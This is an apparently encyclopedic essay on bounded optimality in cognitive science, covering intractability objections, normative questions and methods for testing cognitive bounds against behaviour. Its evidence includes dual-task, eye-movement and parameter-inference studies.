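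Deciding whether a successful table exists is *NP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Every known method for such problems takes impractically long on some large cases, though some formulas are easy to satisfy. Finding the program with the highest expected utility is at least as hard, because the designer could give the open door a utility of one and everything else zero.

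According to Lewis and colleagues, the optimality equation gives the limit that evolution, culture or learning could reach with the given machine, but doesn't describe how these processes work. The problem also has to stay stable long enough for them to operate. For example, a program that suited last season's penalty takers may be out of date before the goalkeeper has finished learning it.

The goalkeeper's week of training counts toward the resources used to find her program if her history starts after the training, and toward the resources used to run the program if her history starts before the training.

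### The objection from intractability

A problem is *intractable* if no method can solve every case of it in a realistic time. Many functions that psychologists have proposed to describe rational thought are intractable, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists accept. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) argue in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* that such a function cannot describe what people do, since people usually respond within seconds or minutes.

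Chater and Oaksford had replied that people need not calculate the function. Just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics, people can behave as if they had calculated the best response, because evolution or long learning has given them successful methods. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish five things that "as if" might mean here and conclude that none of them removes the problem. One is that the brain gets the result by a physical process other than computation. They compare this with claims that soap bubbles can quickly find the shortest network connecting a set of points, another intractable problem, and say that such claims have always proved unfounded. The earlier *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) rejects the reply that people compute an intractable function by using heuristics. It recommends instead changing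 the theory of what people compute.

Bounded optimality answers this first objection because every program in the program space, including the best one, runs on the machine and produces its actions on time. The best program's policy may differ greatly from the one an unlimited computer would produce, but the theorist never claims that the agent computes the unlimited computer's policy.

The more serious objection is about how the program is selected. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three theories of how thinking can be tractable. In the first, by Lieder and Griffiths, people make the best use of limited resources; in the second, they have a toolbox of simple heuristics; and in the third, their minds consist entirely of specialised modules. All three rely on evolution to supply an architecture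 that makes thinking tractable. Rich and colleagues define the problem evolution would have to solve in each case and prove that it is intractable. They also find that classical rationality could evolve tractably but would be intractable to use.

Das had reached a similar conclusion about engineering. He writes that bounded optimality shifts the burden of rationality to the designer, "but the burden still exists". It would be extremely hard to design the best program for any reasonably complex problem, or to prove that a given program is the best.

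Adding a constraint doesn't always make a design problem harder, although Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies heuristics, and his colleagues have argued that optimisation becomes more demanding with each one. Laurence and colleagues also studied environments whose responses depend on the agent's past actions, and where an action can have more than one result. In these environments, deciding whether any successful agent exists is harder, on the usual assumptions, if the agent can remember its whole history than if it sees only the current state. The memory limit leaves fewer candidate agents to consider. When each action has only one possible result, the two problems are equally hard.

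The standard remains meaningful despite the intractability results. The best program for the chess computer exists whether or not anyone can find it, just as a shortest route through a thousand cities exists even if nobody has worked it out. But someone who explains people's behavior by saying that they run the best program also needs to explain what process could have produced it.

How serious this is depends partly on the size of the program space. When a program is a single threshold, as in signal detection, trial and error can find a good one quickly. Russell and Subramanian's method for ordering decision rules needs about 1.3 million steps for 40 rules. Many psychological models have program spaces this small, so practice could plausibly bring people close to the optimum, but this is much less plausible when the space contains every program a brain could run.

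Another possible reply is that the proofs concern methods that must work in every case, while evolution has dealt with only one world and may have been lucky. But the claim that it was lucky needs its own historical evidence. Weakening the goal may not help much either. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* reports that guaranteeing even minimal rationality would take astronomical resources, with or without several plausible extra assumptions.

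Das's own solution is to use the best known program. He suggests choosing the one we would install if we had to let an artificial agent control our own behavior in that area. A designer can apply this standard, but it depends on current knowledge as well as on the machine. If someone invents a better chess program tomorrow, today's best program will no longer meet the standard, even though the computer is the same.

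### What a bounded agent ought to do

Lewis and colleagues also turn the equation into a norm, a standard for what an agent ought to do. A bounded agent should do whatever the best program for its machine would do. This seems to fit the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth can't lift it, so she isn't obliged to, though perhaps she ought to phone for help. Bounded optimality never requires a policy outside the machine's policy set, so in this respect it does not require anything impossible.

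The agent in the row of rooms can set every lever as the successful table requires, but it may have no practical way to find that table. The norm satisfies "ought implies can" if "can" means only being able to run the program, but it may not if "can" also means being able to find it. Intractability therefore matters for the norm as well as for explanations of behavior.

Some philosophers reject the principle for beliefs. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argue that a person's evidence can justify a belief that her normal cognitive limits prevent her from forming. A mother, for instance, may be psychologically unable to accept that her son is guilty of a crime, even though her evidence justifies believing it. They also point out that most students may be unable to meet a teacher's standard for an A. The reply in the encyclopedia is that some students can meet such a standard, and that a standard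 no possible student could meet would be unreasonable.

The norm is easier to defend as a way of evaluating programs than as advice to agents. A designer can use it to choose between two programs for a mail sorter, because the designer controls which one runs. But "run your best program" is little help to a goalkeeper during a match. If she has no way to discover that program, we can still use the norm to measure how far her current one falls short, but we can't use it to blame her.

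Cherniak's *minimal rationality* is much less demanding. It requires an agent to take some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires, and sometimes to remove some of the contradictions among its beliefs. Cherniak argues that people often have better things to do than keep their beliefs perfectly consistent. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objects that such conditions may be too weak to describe an agent at all. For example, someone who removes a few contradictions on only one day of the week would satisfy the consistency condition.

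We can judge this person more definitely by bounded optimality. She falls short if her brain could run a program that also checks her beliefs on other days, and this would improve her life on average. If checking would take time from something more valuable, she may be right to leave even obvious contradictions alone. Comparing 140 beliefs in pairs at one second per pair takes about two hours and 42 minutes, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what else she could do with the time.

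Minimal rationality is a low threshold that helps decide whether something counts as a rational agent. Bounded optimality sets the highest score a machine can reach. Nearly every real agent is likely to miss that score, so measuring how far an agent falls short is more useful than simply calling it irrational. In the mostly red room, an agent that follows its sensor scores 0.10 points per press less than the best program, while one that does the opposite of its sensor scores 0.70 less.

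### Is every agent optimal for some machine?

Suppose a manufacturer has soldered the lamp agent's wires so that it always presses the color opposite to its reading. The agent is right 20 percent of the time in either room. But the machine can run only this one program, so the program is the best available to it, and the agent is bounded-optimal by Russell and Subramanian's definition.

The same problem arises for any agent, not only a badly wired device, if a theorist counts everything the agent has learned as part of its machine. The agent then has only one possible program, so it seems that no agent can ever be irrational.

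The usual reply is that a theorist needs independent evidence for each bound. A theorist who says that the goalkeeper dives early because her machine allows only early dives needs other evidence of that limit, such as her reaction times in different tasks (see the next section). Lewis and colleagues require that the behavior to be explained not influence the choice of program, but this rule alone does not supply such evidence, because they allow theorists to estimate properties of the machine from behavior.

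Independent evidence about a machine's limits rules out invented bounds. For example, a personal computer that plays terrible chess can run other programs, since anyone can install one. The soldered lamp agent has only one program, so it is correct to call it bounded-optimal, but this is almost no evidence in the agent's favor. A buyer should compare the machines as well as the programs, because another machine with the same sensor could score 0.90 in the mostly red room.

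The reply does not fully solve the problem, because a very detailed description can be true. A perfect brain scan might show that at this instant the goalkeeper's nerves allow only an early dive. That evidence would be independent of the dive but would still leave only one possible program.

The theorist still has to say which skills and habits could have been different, and the answer depends on the purpose of the judgment. Someone designing a robot goalkeeper can change all of its software, while a coach can change only what a player can learn before the next match.

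## Testing a proposed bound against behaviour

The goalkeeper may dive early because her nerves are slow, or because she has a bad habit. A theorist who blames her nerves can work out how the best program for a goalkeeper with such nerves would behave, and then see whether she behaves that way. The test goes as follows:

1. Describe the machine, the adaptation environment and the utility function.
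2. Find the program with the highest expected utility, without using the behavior to be explained.
3. Simulate that program in the evaluation environment.
4. Compare the simulated behavior with what people do.
5. Remove or change one bound, and repeat from step 2.

The theorist has to find a new best program each time the machine changes. For example, a lamp agent adapted to the mostly red room with a sensor that errs 20 percent of the time always presses "red". If the theorist gives the simulated agent a perfect sensor but doesn't change its program, it still always presses "red", and the sensor noise seems to make no difference. With the best program for the perfect sensor, it presses the matching button every time.

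Howes, Lewis and Singh revise the bounds when a prediction fails. But a theorist who keeps revising them will eventually match almost any behaviour, so a single good match is weak evidence. Seeing which versions of the machine fail is more informative.

### Four types of explanation

Lewis and colleagues distinguish four types of explanation. They differ in whether the machine has bounds, and in whether the agent adapted to an environment other than the one where someone observes it. Suppose an experimenter watches a lamp agent in the even room, where the lamp is red half the time. Each type predicts something about its behavior there:

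| Type of explanation | Sensor | Adapted to | Prediction in the even room | What must fail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Perfect | Even room | Always presses the matching button | Nothing |
| Ecological optimality | Perfect | Mostly red room | Always presses the matching button | Optimality |
| Bounded optimality | Wrong 20% of the time | Even room | Follows the sensor and is right 80% of the time | Optimality |
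| Ecological bounded optimality | Wrong 20% of the time | Mostly red room | Always presses "red" | All of the above |

If the agent always presses the matching button, the first explanation succeeds. Lewis and colleagues call this the most powerful kind of explanation because it needs neither a bound nor an earlier environment. If the agent always presses "red", the first three explanations fail, and only the combination of a faulty sensor and a mostly red past environment explains the behaviour. The theorist then has to show that both parts are necessary by removing each in turn and then both together.

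### A case with no bounds

The analysis of the Wason card task is an ecological-optimality explanation. The simulated person has no limits on memory or calculation, so only the goal and the adaptation environment can vary. If the goal is to check the rule, turning over the correct cards, the A and the 2, is worth 100 points. Under the same goal, turning over the A and the 7 is worth 99 points when the properties named in the rule are rare and 76 when they are common. The A and the 7, the most common human answer, are the best choice only when the goal is to gain information about rare properties.

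This meets the requirement for an ecological-optimality explanation, because only 4 percent of people gave the answer predicted from the experimenter's goal and cards. It also removes one reason to suppose that people's ability to reason is limited, since an unlimited reasoner with the right past and goal would also give the common answer. The explanation is weaker for the people who answered differently. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the 4 percent may have adopted the goal of checking the rule, and that those who turned over only the A may have been more sensitive to the cost of time. But a theorist who gives each group its own utility function can fit any split between the answers, so this account needs independent evidence that the groups' goals differ.

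### Two responses at once

Psychologists have long asked whether people can select two responses at the same time. In the standard experiment, a person receives two signals, such as a tone and then a visual pattern, and has to respond to both in order. When the signals come a second apart, the tasks hardly interfere. As the gap shrinks, the second response gets slower. Many psychologists took this slowing as proof of a bound, a *serial bottleneck* in the stage of processing that selects responses, which can select only one at a time. Others, notably Meyer and Kieras, replied that the slowing might come from the program people follow, in which they select both responses at once and hold the second one back to avoid giving them in the wrong order.

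Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009), in *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints*, tested both ideas on four experiments that Eric Schumacher and colleagues had run. In the first three, people responded to both the tone and the pattern by hand. In the fourth, they responded aloud to the tone and pressed a key for the pattern. The gap between the signals ranged from 50 milliseconds to one second, and the second task had an easy and a hard version.

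Each response earned 100 points minus one point for every 10 milliseconds it took, so responses at 400 and 600 milliseconds earned 60 and 40 points. People lost 100 points for a wrong answer or for giving two answers in the wrong order. They received money in proportion to their points.

This payoff gives people a reason to delay the second response, whether or not they have a bottleneck. Suppose a pair of responses in the right order earns about 100 points, and each response time varies independently with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. Every extra 10 milliseconds between the responses loses a point but makes a reversal less likely. The best average interval is then about 155 milliseconds. Someone whose times vary twice as much should leave about 260 milliseconds.

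It is also safer to be too slow than too fast. The steadier person loses about 32 points per trial with an interval 100 milliseconds too short, but only about 7 with one 100 milliseconds too long. In the real experiments, 20 of the 28 people who missed their predicted best interval were clearly too slow.

### Why the payoff has to choose the program

The psychologists Byrne and Anderson had already modelled the same experiments using ACT-R, a general theory of the mind's architecture that includes a serial bottleneck. Their models accounted for 92 to 99 percent of the variation in average response times. But Byrne and Anderson had chosen how the simulated person coordinated the two tasks, and Howes and colleagues wanted to know how much of the fit came from that choice.

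They reconstructed the models and tried 12 plausible strategies on the same architecture. With a one-second gap, all 12 gave similar response times. With a 50-millisecond gap, in the hard version of the fourth experiment, the predicted time for the second response ranged across strategies from less than 500 to more than 700 milliseconds. Some strategies fitted people's data, and others would have fitted data that showed no slowing.

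Howes and colleagues concluded that Byrne and Anderson's good fit came from the particular strategies and did not show that the architecture explained the data. A poor fit would have been just as hard to interpret, because another strategy on the same architecture might have fit better. Selecting the strategy by its payoff removes the freedom to choose one that fits the data. The architecture then predicts one behaviour, or a few with equal payoff, and that prediction can be wrong.

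### Serial and parallel machines

Howes and colleagues based their own machine on EPIC, an architecture that can select several responses at once. They simulated a separate machine for each participant, and set its average processing times and their variability using only the trials with a one-second gap. They then simulated 99 strategies, which differed in how much of the second task the person postponed and for how long. They used the strategy that earned the most points to make predictions for the four shorter gaps.

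Next they changed the machine and repeated the analysis. One version added a serial bottleneck. Another removed a limit on the hands. In the original machine, starting a second movement before the hand had finished processing the first caused an error. The table shows how much of the variation in each person's second response times each machine accounted for, averaged over people. The last column shows in how many of the eight conditions people's average times were within the range the machine predicted.

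| Machine | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 | Conditions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial selection, hand movements interfere | 92% | 88% | 82% | 89% | 7 |
| Parallel selection, hand movements interfere | 89% | 84% | 77% | 85% | 5 |
| Parallel selection, no interference | 88% | 75% | 72% | 85% | 2 |

(Lewis and colleagues' later summary of the study quotes the middle row without saying which machine it describes.)

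The serial machine fitted best in every experiment, and its advantage over the parallel machine was too consistent across the 30 people analysed to be due to chance. But both machines produced the slowing that psychologists had taken as proof of a bottleneck. In the parallel machine, the slowing comes from people protecting themselves against their own variability. The slowing therefore cannot show that a bottleneck exists, so evidence for one must come from the small differences in how well the machines fit.

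These differences are modest. The percentages measure whether the predicted times rise and fall in the right pattern, so a machine can score well even if all its predictions are too fast. The serial machine's average error is also smaller, but only by 6 to 11 milliseconds. Two of the ten averages behind each person's percentage come from the one-second gap that was used to set the machine's processing times, so they provide little test of its predictions. Howes and colleagues also warn that the result depends on their other assumptions, such as how long seeing and selecting take relative to each other. Different assumptions might narrow or widen the gap between the machines.

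Both machines also systematically mispredicted how the gap between signals changed the effect of a harder second task. Making the second task harder slowed people less when the signals came close together than when the gap was long, because some of the extra processing could happen while they were holding back anyway. The difference was 32 to 44 milliseconds, whereas the parallel machine predicted 82 to 142. The serial machine came closer, but its predicted range included the human figure only in the fourth experiment.

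The individual results are in some ways more persuasive than the averages. One person in the fourth experiment showed almost no slowing. This person had the least variable response times of the six and the fastest first response relative to the second, and so had little risk of a reversal and little reason to wait. The parallel machine predicted this nearly flat pattern from the one-second trials alone.

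The same machine accounted for 66 percent of the variation between people in the fourth experiment, but only 2, 27 and 8 percent in the other three. Howes and colleagues suggest that people differed too little in those three experiments to leave much to explain. Two people did worse than any strategy the theorists considered plausible, since at the shortest gap they would have been faster finishing one task before starting the other.

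### Looking along a row of words

In the dual-task study, people practised for thousands of trials, so Howes and colleagues used the experiment itself as the adaptation environment. In *The Adaptive Nature of Eye Movements in Linguistic Tasks*, Lewis, Shvartsman and Singh (2013) had people judge whether a row of six four-letter strings contained only words, a task in which people's earlier reading also mattered. Half of the rows contained a single nonword, and people answered by pressing a button. Three payoff schemes weighted speed and accuracy differently, but all three depended only on the button press, not on where people looked.

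The simulated reader takes in noisy evidence about the string it is looking at and continually updates two beliefs, one about that string and one about the whole row. When either belief reaches its threshold, the reader starts to prepare an eye movement or a button press. Preparation takes time, and evidence keeps arriving during it. Lewis and colleagues simulated a grid of threshold pairs and kept the pair that earned the most under each payoff.

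Both thresholds were higher when the payoff favored accuracy, so the model predicted that people would look at each string for longer. They did, although nobody paid them for their eye movements. This is good evidence that a person's program, including how long the eyes rest on each string, adapts to the payoff. It is not yet evidence for a particular bound, because an agent with no delays in its eyes or hands would also gather more evidence when accuracy paid more.

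To test the delays, Lewis and colleagues compared four versions of the machine. The full version included the time it takes for signals to get from the eye to the brain, to prepare an eye movement and to carry it out. Another version had none of these delays, and two had some. All four kept the noise in perception. They found the best thresholds for each version over a range of noise levels and compared the predicted looking times with people's. The full version came closest and the version without delays did worst, even when each had the noise level that suited it best.

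Tuning the noise separately for each version made the comparison fairer. If all four had used the level that best suited the full machine, the others might have fit worse only because the noise was wrong for them. But the comparison uses only three data points, the average looking time for each payoff, and each version had one adjustable number to fit them with. Lewis and colleagues report that other measures gave similar results. They also took the delays from earlier research, which makes the full version's success more impressive than if they had tuned all its numbers.

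They classify this as ecological bounded optimality, so they need evidence for the role of past reading as well as for the delays. The shorter looks at common words are evidence that past reading matters. Removing the word frequencies from the model would be a more direct test, though a reader who expected all words equally would have no obvious reason to look longer at a rare one. The model also makes the sharper prediction that, under enough pressure for speed, the difference in looking time between common and rare words should disappear, because the reader prepares each eye movement before it has any evidence about the word.

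### Different machines, same behavior

Lieder and Griffiths begin their case for combining rational models with cognitive limits from the fact that infinitely many mechanisms can generate any given observation. Looking for the best program helps because only a few of each proposed machine's possible programs then need to be tested, but it doesn't limit which machines can be proposed. Lewis and colleagues caution that other bounds or environments might have fitted equally well in the Wason analysis. The same caveat applies to their own bounded explanations.

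In the even room, a lamp agent with a faulty sensor and a color-blind one will both press "red" forever if their pasts were mostly red, so watching them for longer will never tell them apart. Changing the payoff can. Suppose they return to the mostly red room, where a correct "green" press now earns five points and a correct "red" press still earns one. The agent with the faulty sensor does best by following its sensor, which earns an average of 1.12 points per press, compared with 0.90 for always pressing "red". The color-blind agent can still do no better than 0.90, so once both have had time to adapt, only the agent with the faulty sensor presses "green".

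Experiments with several payoffs are useful for studying bounds because a new payoff can change a person's program but not her machine, so a single description of the machine has to work under every payoff. People also need enough practice for their programs to change. Howes and colleagues found that in the second and third experiments, people were still getting faster between the last two sessions, so some of the remaining mismatch in those experiments might reflect unfinished learning.

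The test is also weak when different programs earn nearly the same payoff. In the Wason task, someone who wants to check a rule about rare properties loses only one point in a hundred by turning over the wrong cards. A theory of the best program still makes a definite prediction, but people gain little by behaving as it predicts. Howes and colleagues therefore plotted the expected payoff for every interval between the responses, not only the best one. In the hard version of the fourth experiment, four of the six people were on their predicted curve at the shortest gap. Being on the curve supports the theory's account of what each interval would earn a person, even if she has not found the interval at its peak.

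### Where the numbers come from

A description of a machine contains numbers, such as the length of a delay or the amount of noise. The theorist can measure them in another task, set them from another part of the same experiment, or tune them until the model matches the behaviour to be explained. Each option gives the model more freedom than the one before. The word-list study took its delays from other research and tuned its noise. The dual-task study set its numbers from the one-second trials, a method called *calibration*, so its predictions for the remaining trials could still be wrong.

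Calibration can show whether a goalkeeper dives early because she is slow or because she has a bad habit. Suppose a shot takes 450 milliseconds to reach the goal and a full dive takes her 500, so she has to start 50 milliseconds before the kick. Her reaction time in a simple test with lights and buttons is 200 milliseconds, so the last useful thing she can see is what the kicker does 250 milliseconds before he strikes the ball. If she starts her dive 150 milliseconds before the kick, her speed doesn't explain the extra 100 milliseconds. The extra time might still be worthwhile if some shots are much faster than others, just as variable response times made a longer interval worthwhile. The theorist can calculate whether it is before attributing the early dive to habit.

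Parameter values taken from earlier studies may not suit a new model. Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, point out that the earlier studies may have used different methods and different people. They criticise modellers who use such values without checking how much the results depend on them. They also criticise modellers who accept an implausible value because it fits, when it may be making up for a mistake elsewhere in the model. Some modellers report only that they fitted the parameters, without explaining how, so nobody can repeat the work.

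Kangasrääsiö and colleagues recommend *approximate Bayesian computation*, which estimates how plausible each possible value is instead of finding only the best one. In its simplest form, the theorist draws many values from a range that seems reasonable beforehand, runs the model with each, and keeps those whose simulated behavior is close to the real behavior. Suppose a lamp agent that follows its sensor gets 80 of 100 presses right, and any error rate from 0 to 50 percent seems equally likely at first. If the theorist keeps the error rates whose simulated agents get between 78 and 82 presses right, about 95 percent of those rates will be between roughly 13 and 29 percent, an uncertainty that a single best estimate of 20 percent would not show.

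The method can also show that a question cannot be answered from the data. Suppose the theorist allows both the sensor and the finger to make mistakes. The model then predicts 80 correct presses on average if the sensor errs 20 percent of the time and the finger is perfect, if the sensor is perfect and the finger slips 20 percent of the time, or if each has an error rate of about 11 percent. The retained values form a band between the two extremes, and more fitting to these presses will not narrow it to a point. The theorist needs a different experiment, such as asking the agent to press "green" regardless of the lamp.

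Fitting a bounded-optimal model is especially slow because each new parameter value describes a slightly different machine, and the theorist has to find the best program for it again. One example from Kangasrääsiö and colleagues is a model of how people search a drop-down menu, which has to learn its program by trial and error before it can predict anything. They therefore combine the method with *Bayesian optimization*, which uses the results so far to choose which values to simulate next. They say this makes it practical to estimate tens of parameters at once.

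Even with a better fitting method, matching the behavior a machine was tuned to shows only that the machine can produce that behavior, and doesn't count as a prediction. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues recommend checking the tuned model against data not used in the tuning. In the word-list study, for example, a theorist could choose the noise level using two of the payoffs and then predict the looking times under the third.

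### When the best program is only approximate

The dual-task and word-list studies had program spaces small enough to search thoroughly. For richer tasks, such as the menu search, theorists usually train a program by reinforcement learning and hope it ends up close to the best one. In *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior*, Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for building such models, based on a decade of work with them. The theorist writes the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard description of a world whose state the agent can change by acting but cannot see directly. The theorist can then add bounds such as noisy vision or poor memory to the model of the agent, and training replaces the rules that modellers used to write by hand.

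Chandramouli and colleagues warn of pitfalls in choosing the rewards, training the program, estimating the parameters and comparing the models. These tasks are hard to separate, since a mistake in one can look like a result in another. Suppose a theorist trains a lamp agent that has a faulty sensor and is equally likely to be in the mostly red room or the even room. Its best program follows the sensor and scores 0.80, but training might stop too early, at the program that always presses "red" and scores 0.70. The simulated agent then looks color-blind. If real agents follow their sensors, the theorist may reject a correct description of the machine, or raise the reward for "green" until the model fits and end up with the wrong utility function.

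The mistake is easy to catch here because the agent has only four deterministic programs and the theorist can score them all. With a larger model, nobody can check every program. The theorist can still train it several times from different starting points, and try the same training method on a smaller version of the task where the best program is known. If the method doesn't find the best program there, the theorist can conclude little about the bound from a mismatch between the full model and people.
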